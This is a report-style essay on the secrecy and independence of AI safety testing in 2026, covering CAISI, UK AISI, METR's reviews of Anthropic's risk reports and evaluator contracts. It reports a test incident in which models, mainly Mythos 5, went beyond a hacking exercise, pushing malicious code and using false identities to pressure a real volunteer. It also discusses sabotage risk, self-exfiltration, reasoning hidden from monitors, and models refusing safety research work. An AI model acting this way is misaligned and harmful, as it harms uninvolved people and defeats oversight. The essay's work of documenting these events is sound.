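The White House has since drawn up a general framework for testing advanced models, which is also voluntary. It announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, but had not released the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework fails Thompson's condition for tolerable secrecy because Americans know it exists but cannot debate rules they have not read.

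### What only a state can see

A private evaluator can measure whether a model finds flaws in the software that runs a power station. Intelligence officers may know that a hostile government is looking for those flaws, which makes the finding alarming, or that engineers have quietly repaired them, which makes it much less so. Nuclear weapons risks are even harder to assess without a security clearance, because the tester may not recognise that a model's answer comes close to a secret design.

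Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes more use of this advantage. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes its main provisions. The Treasury, the government's cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, must develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. They also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA then decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company may therefore never learn why the government thinks its model is dangerous, which is usually the public's position.

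Classified knowledge improves a reviewer's judgment but makes that judgment harder to check. If officials announce that a model adds little to the threat, an outside expert can't tell whether they think the model is weak or the attackers are incompetent. The expert might have good reasons to dispute a claim about the model but no basis for disputing one about the attackers.

### What the two offices publish

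The British institute publishes findings about named models from companies it depends on. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Anthropic models, one of them an unreleased version, often refused to help with the research. In the spring of 2026 the institute also tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which some people had dismissed as marketing hype. It judged the model "a step up over previous frontier models", according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic's critics had more reason to believe this from the institute than from the company.

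In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was likely to keep testing models and sharing results within government.

NIST still lists new work from CAISI, so the Associated Press exaggerated slightly when it later wrote that the office had stopped publishing its research. The new work includes evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. Apart from a joint exercise with the British institute, all the evaluations NIST lists from 2026 are of Chinese models.

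One innocent explanation for this pattern is that anyone can download these Chinese models, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and has no trade secrets to protect. Even so, an American business can read about the weaknesses of a Chinese model but not about those of the American model it is more likely to use. When CAISI publishes nothing about an American model, it may have found no problems, found something alarming, or never tested the model.

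CAISI is more open about its methods. It has asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring *uplift*, the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a harmful task. A biologist who thinks such tests rely too heavily on textbook questions can object before the guidance becomes final. Cotra wants this kind of public challenge while methods remain unsettled, but the biologist will probably not see what happens when CAISI applies the method to a new American model.

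### Companies, ministers and careers

A tester that embarrasses a company may lose access to the company's next model. The British institute, UK AISI, has described its tests of three Anthropic models as part of its "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic", which gives it reasons to be tactful. Anthropic's refusal to submit a model shows that the threat of losing access is real, but the institute's published criticism of Anthropic's models, including the report on the July incident described below, suggests that it hasn't given in to that threat.

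Ministers have more direct control. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That is defensible as an elected government's choice of priorities, but it also meant that someone worried about a biased model could no longer hope for the institute's help, however skilled and honest its testers were.

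The American office has been much less stable. In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) urged Congress to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover. The institute is close to Trump's own movement. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a reason. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI as acting director.

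In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, but more money would do little for the public if officials could still block the findings it paid for.

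People move between the testers and the companies in both directions. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move suggests misconduct, and a government that refused to hire from AI companies would have few experts to choose from. British civil servants may need approval for outside jobs after they leave, which offers some protection. The Burns case is a poor model for policing such ties. A sensible conflict-of-interest rule would treat former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike, because hostility to one company gives its rivals an advantage.

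### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord's legal weight fairly well.

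The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

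None of the deadlines is for publishing an audit report, either. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm, and the public might never learn what the firm found. The government could prevent this by setting conditions for who may act as an auditor, and some proposals would have CAISI license evaluators. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. By early November, though, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

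### When the tester caused the danger

Testing can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 the British institute tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had left the models connected to the internet, and as a "trusted testing partner" it had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. In ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nearly all of these actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two from an OpenAI model. In the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

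The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. On 4 August, it published a summary and a technical report, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic said the same day that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test such models safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic promised a detailed analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

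The institute admitted that some of its instructions had wrongly led the model to think the task had no permitted solution, that nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since tightened its instructions, monitoring and internet access. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* observed that the institute did not name the other five models, which had behaved well. Their names would have helped customers compare products, and it is hard to see how they would have helped an attacker.

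UK AISI and Anthropic each had an interest in the result of their own investigations, since the institute could have blamed the model and Anthropic could have blamed the test. On 23 October they published separate analyses, which readers could compare. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI argued that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, so it did not use the model's conduct to excuse its own. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Both accounts are more believable because each organisation accepted a conclusion that hurt it.

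The institute's researchers also reran the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. These results are evidence that the faulty instructions were not the whole cause, which matters for the dispute over blame.

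In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still agreeing on its scope. That is better than no review, but it shares a weakness of company audits, because the body under review picks the reviewer and helps decide the questions. The volunteer whom the model tried to deceive had no say in either choice. He had never agreed to take part in a government experiment, and he might well have asked why anyone thought it acceptable to run one on the open internet.

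### From the tester to the citizen

A British citizen can request the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act, because the institute is part of a government department. Officials must normally answer within 20 working days. If they refuse because disclosure would damage a company's commercial interests, they must show that this damage outweighs the public interest in openness, and the citizen can appeal to the Information Commissioner. Officials don't have to apply this balancing test to material from the intelligence agencies. The Act also exempts information that someone else supplied in confidence. This exemption could cover documents that Anthropic hands over, but it is less likely to cover test results that the institute's own staff produced, so a request for those results has a better chance of succeeding.

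American freedom of information law exempts classified information and confidential business information from disclosure. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the rules for testing are hard to obtain through a lawsuit, individual test results will be harder. The law may not cover the audits under the White House Accord at all, because it applies to the records of government agencies, and a private auditor's report becomes an agency record only if an agency obtains it.

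Elected representatives can ask questions that officials find harder to ignore. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June 2026, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Other members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. Officials do not have to answer a letter from one senator. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only with the support of the majority party, which in this case was the president's. British MPs can question the technology secretary, who may decline to give details on grounds of national security or commercial confidence. A parliamentary committee has also made a request directly to Anthropic.

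State auditors can see more of the files. Britain's National Audit Office and America's Government Accountability Office have legal rights to see departments' records, and both normally publish their findings. They mainly examine whether an office spends its money well and does its job. An audit of the British institute could establish why nobody was watching the July tests as they ran, but it would not determine whether Mythos 5 was safe enough to release. British law also bars the auditor from questioning the merits of government policy, including the decision to leave testing voluntary.

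## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the evidence the public could not see

State auditors do not examine such safety judgments, but METR, a non-profit evaluator, has examined several of Anthropic's with the company's permission. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a long assessment of how fast the company's research was progressing. METR saw far more evidence for the assessment than for the first review, and Anthropic withheld far more of it from the public.

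### The pilot review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on harmful aims of its own would help cause a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding a weakness in a program for a later model to use, or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

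METR read the full report, samples from Anthropic's tests, and a critique by one of the company's internal teams. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR could publish the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what the company had removed from the published version. METR considered how much was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good, whether the company had fairly weighed them against the public's interest in openness, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. They covered topics such as how the company trains its models and filters the training data. METR judged the redactions justified on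 balance.

Only one group of redactions was material to METR's conclusions. It concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of the evidence it had shown the reviewers. Readers could then see that METR had relied on an estimate of the increase in computing power, but they still could not see the estimate.

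The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The public saw only the improved argument, so it could not tell how weak the first one had been. One remaining disagreement was that METR thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without stating them in the written reasoning that Anthropic monitored. METR considered this unlikely, and too minor to change the overall verdict.

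METR warned at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. It had worked mostly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, and a dishonest company could prepare both to mislead reviewers. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic reasoned well from its records, but much weaker evidence that the records were complete.

### A survey with a missing answer

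In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its staff also spent three weeks that spring attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such an attack partly addresses the worry about gaming, because the tester does not have to rely on the company's description of its defences.

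METR's harshest review came in May and concerned the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A model that could do the work of scientists might speed up the design of weapons, or of still more powerful models, so much that no one could prepare for the results. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

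Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. Its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic's summary had counted one person's blank answer as a "no". METR also found a gap in the main argument. Anthropic had looked for signs that AI could take over research completely, but AI might speed up research greatly, and dangerously, well before then.

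METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public account of the model automating an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

METR agreed with Anthropic, but the more important point is that the company had reached a plausible answer by a poor method. The same method might give a wrong answer about the next, more capable model. Few outsiders could have caught the miscounted reply from a summary of the survey. This is probably the clearest example in the series of a cleared reviewer finding an error that would have gone unnoticed in open debate.

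Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. METR published both reviews, explained the differences in an appendix and told readers to prefer the original review, which judged the report as METR had first received it. This avoided the pilot's drawback, since readers could see the argument before anyone corrected it.

The February report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In October 2025, by contrast, the public had received a second opinion on what was withheld.

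### The terms of October 2026

After the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in *embedded evaluators*, cleared reviewers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The company announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making", but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this information and provide the public with evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

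Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

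Under this arrangement, Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's reports. It can still redact material, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This could deter a company from removing embarrassing passages without good reason, but only if the reviewer is willing to object.

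Anthropic likened the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Gyges (2026) made this objection in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the title's question "No." Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

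The flat "No" is hard to reconcile with the May review, since a reviewer with no independence would be unlikely to tell readers that the company's evidence was inadequate. The social ties are still a concern, because reviewers can be captured without being consciously dishonest. Money seems a smaller problem. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive without Anthropic's goodwill, though it could not replace Anthropic's data.

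Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, meaning that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it named SecureBio, a non-profit group that works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Unlike METR and SecureBio, Accenture has a commercial interest in customers trusting Claude, because in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt it. This may not make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, but it would give a sceptic reason to discount a favourable report.

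Anthropic chose all of these evaluators itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its public mission. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. A reviewer chosen by the trust would have had less reason to worry about what Anthropic's managers thought.

The old terms still applied to a review published five days after the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made minor changes that did not alter their conclusions.

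METR deserves credit for disclosing the veto, but an unused veto is only limited reassurance. Readers see only the reviews that a company allowed, so they cannot tell how often it would have blocked a less favorable one. A veto can also make reviewers censor themselves in advance, like Pettit's writers, and in this case the company under review held the veto.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

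On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In the longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find the faults in one model before the company builds a stronger one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time posts worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building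 AI*, METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably getting better about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a program so that it runs, has a clear right answer or test of success. The finding may not apply to messier work, such as deciding which research idea is worth a year's effort.

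The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That rate amounts to about two years of the company's earlier progress in one year.

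Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR stressed its uncertainty and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought that other causes besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. The public therefore needs the 80% figure to tell whether the company has improved a little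 or its products are doing much of the work of building their successors, but has less evidence for that figure than for any other.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential material that might help competitors move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and state whether a finding depended heavily on missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

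These disclosures largely meet Thompson's condition for tolerable secrecy. The secrets are shallow, because readers know that they exist and roughly where they lie. But METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one the company had announced three weeks earlier, in October, which confined redactions to narrow categories. The work had begun two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. If it does, the next assessment should follow the narrower terms.

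Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. If the number of finished experiments at a company triples, for example, AI may be doing excellent research, or staff may be running many trivial experiments because they have become so easy to run. Someone who has run a large laboratory might know how to tell the two apart. METR's word would have been a fairly good substitute for publication if the evidence had been clear, but outside experts have the most to add when insiders disagree or are unsure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the central conclusion to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Lafont's objection to deferring to the majority of a minipublic applies here too, because readers can't tell whether any doubters had the better argument.

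News reports left out even the published qualifications. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

In July, METR had given an example of a claim that outsiders could check. It started from the public figure that Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, and estimated how much more research each of them got done. Writing code is only part of the job, so the increase in research must be less than eightfold. One standard economic formula raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time that researchers previously spent coding. If that share was half, the result is the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times as much research.

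The July estimate is cruder than the November one, and it measures something else, since a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. But anyone can challenge it and show exactly where it goes wrong. A reader who thinks researchers spent only a quarter of their time on code can put in 0.25 and get about 1.7. Another may doubt METR's openly stated assumption that a line written by AI is worth as much as one written by a person.

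### Just under a factor of two

The second document of 5 November was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had given METR the private version of its August report, so METR could compare it with the public version.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

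Anthropic can fairly reply that 1.97 is less than two and that its best estimate was lower still. Its public sentence stated that estimate accurately but left out the doubt, which was a large part of what mattered in a document about whether the company was approaching a dangerous threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to its threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so METR was checking the company against a threshold that the company sets and can change.

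Only a reviewer who had read both versions and was free to publish could have found and disclosed this discrepancy. Anthropic let METR publish the comparison even though it was embarrassing, which is some evidence that the company used its redaction right to protect its research methods and not its reputation. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR's criticism influenced the announcement.

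The share sale also complicates the usual rule that a report is more believable when it hurts the company under review. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in late October that Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the American securities regulator. News that the company is improving its models twice as fast would alarm someone worried about losing control of AI, but it may give an investor a reason to buy. METR's finding that Anthropic understated the acceleration clearly went against the company. The finding of acceleration itself was less clearly unfavorable, so readers have less reason to give it extra credence.

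How much an outsider can check varies a good deal from one finding to the next.

| METR's finding | What an outsider can examine | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The February report did not support its conclusion | The report and METR's detailed objections to it | The individual survey answers, including the blank one |
| The August report's public wording was firmer than the private wording | The public sentence, and METR's account of the private one | That METR chose representative passages |
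| Scores are rising at about 1.9 times the old rate | METR's method, the range of results and the lower figure for all developers | The internal data, and METR's choice of the main analysis |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration | METR's general reasoning and its warnings about uncertainty | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The public can largely check METR's two criticisms of Anthropic's reports. They concern what the company wrote, so METR could show readers most of what was wrong by quoting or describing it. The finding about the causes of the acceleration is the hardest for the public to check, and it is the one a government would most need to decide whether to slow the process down.

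### The committee's request

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company would continue to assess.

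The refusal shows how little the arrangement with METR gives anyone else. MPs do not build AI models, so Anthropic's reason applies to them only if they might leak the information. That worry has some basis, because parliamentary privilege protects an MP who reveals a secret in a Commons debate, so Anthropic could not bind the committee with a non-disclosure agreement as it can bind METR. But committees take evidence in private, and White offered neither a private briefing nor a fuller summary.

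The committee might also have asked questions outside METR's task, which was to measure how fast the research was going and why. An MP might want to know whether British hospitals and power companies have time to prepare for hacking tools that improve twice as fast as they planned for. The answer could depend on which abilities are improving fastest, and the MP cannot find out whether the hidden evidence covers that.

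White described the redactions as a trade-off. Anthropic made that trade-off itself, weighing its commercial interest against the public's interest in checking the result. It is accountable for the choice to its shareholders and perhaps to its trust, but not to the committee, which could ask for reasons but could not require more than the letter it received.

### Would publication help the wrong people?

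Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra accepted that readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but argued that they should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

Cotra gave three arguments. The first is that AI companies need to learn from one another. To adopt a rival's method for monitoring models, a company needs to know the method in detail, but social and legal obstacles make it very difficult for competitors to share such details privately. Instead, they learn from what others publish, which is usually too vague to be much use.

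The second argument concerns scientists outside the industry, who now know too little to take a full part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

The third is that published evidence lets people judge the reviewers. If reviewers published only a verdict, nobody could tell a thorough investigation from a lazy one. When they have to explain their evidence and methods, people can more easily see which reviewers are competent, and it is harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

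Anthropic's reason for the redactions conflicts with the first of these, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from what reviewers publish and Anthropic fears that they will. The two aims are compatible when the lessons are about safety, since everyone benefits if a rival copies a good way to catch a misbehaving model. An assessment of acceleration is harder, because the most informative evidence may well describe exactly how Anthropic uses AI to do research faster, and a rival could copy those methods.

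The reason also blurs the line between commercial secrets and hazard information. A method that speeds up research is a commercial secret, but if rapid progress is itself dangerous, as Amodei has argued, the method is hazard information too. Anthropic may sincerely believe this. But the argument would let a company classify nearly everything that gives it a lead as dangerous, and outsiders cannot test the claim without seeing the information. METR can test it, and the October terms let METR state publicly whether a redaction is justified. If METR said whether each important redaction covered material that would help a rival or merely embarrass Anthropic, the public would learn a good deal without seeing any method.

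Anthropic's objection is weaker against the second and third arguments, because neither requires rivals to see anything. The company could give the evidence to a few university scientists under the same confidentiality rules as METR and ask them to publish their own interpretation. If the two teams disagreed, the public would see how much depended on judgment. Access would still be limited to cleared reviewers, and the scientists would need Anthropic's consent, but this would at least test METR's reading of ambiguous evidence against someone else's.

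Anthropic could also publish the evidence later. If the company now makes two years' progress in one, its research methods should go out of date faster, and a description from October 2026 may be of little use to a leading competitor by the end of 2027. Developers further behind might still learn from it. Delayed publication would let outsiders judge whether METR had read the evidence correctly and how far to trust METR next time, but it would come too late to affect Anthropic's decisions in the meantime about how fast to go.

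## Contracts that limit what evaluators can say: early pilots, FrontierMath and the four-company report

METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence about its research. METR's contracts for its early work with AI companies gave it no right to say even that. Evaluators agree to such terms before they have seen any evidence, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's demands can turn it away.

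### The first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in late 2023. Before the split, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in its *system card*, the safety document it published with the model in March 2023, and some people came to think of METR as an auditor.

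METR rejected that description in 2024, calling the work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release a model.

The testers' access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI let them try several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. They could not *fine-tune* the model (train it further on chosen examples) either, and a model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed after a little extra training. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the testers would need to examine the final version and do their own fine-tuning before anyone could reach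 a reliable judgment.

The caveat was candid, but the public saw it because OpenAI chose to print it. Without it, readers might have assumed that outside experts had tested the same model that customers were using, and the contract might well have stopped the experts from correcting them. When a reviewer's name adds credibility to a company's account that the reviewer is not free to dispute, the public can end up worse informed than if there had been no reviewer.

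By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR was publishing its own reports, although it had to submit this one to OpenAI for approval. METR stated in the report that the redactions had not affected its conclusions. Sato, a METR staff member, later replied to a reader online and listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. These redactions seem harmless, and knowing what they were gives readers better grounds for believing METR's statement.

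### The sponsor of FrontierMath

A contract can also hide who is paying for an evaluation. In November 2024 the non-profit research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a *benchmark*, or standard test, of very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. Epoch had good reason to keep the problems secret, because a developer could train a model on leaked answers, which would raise its score without making it better at mathematics. Contributors therefore signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email.

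Epoch also kept secret from many of the contributors that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI already had the problems and most of the solutions for a benchmark that would test its own models.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor and asked for this before the November announcement. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. Epoch told a few of them this, but many never heard it.

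On 20 December Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI had the solutions. Most contributors and the wider public learned about the arrangement in January 2025 from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, and from Besiroglu's reply. The post's author believed that even some of the mathematicians named on the paper had not known about the funding.

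Although the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI before 20 December, it does not explain why so many contributors never learned that an AI company was involved, or why Epoch took another month to describe OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch admitted both failures, and Besiroglu added that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians. People who have signed a confidentiality agreement may easily say less than it allows, because they could lose the contract by saying too much and usually lose nothing by saying too little.

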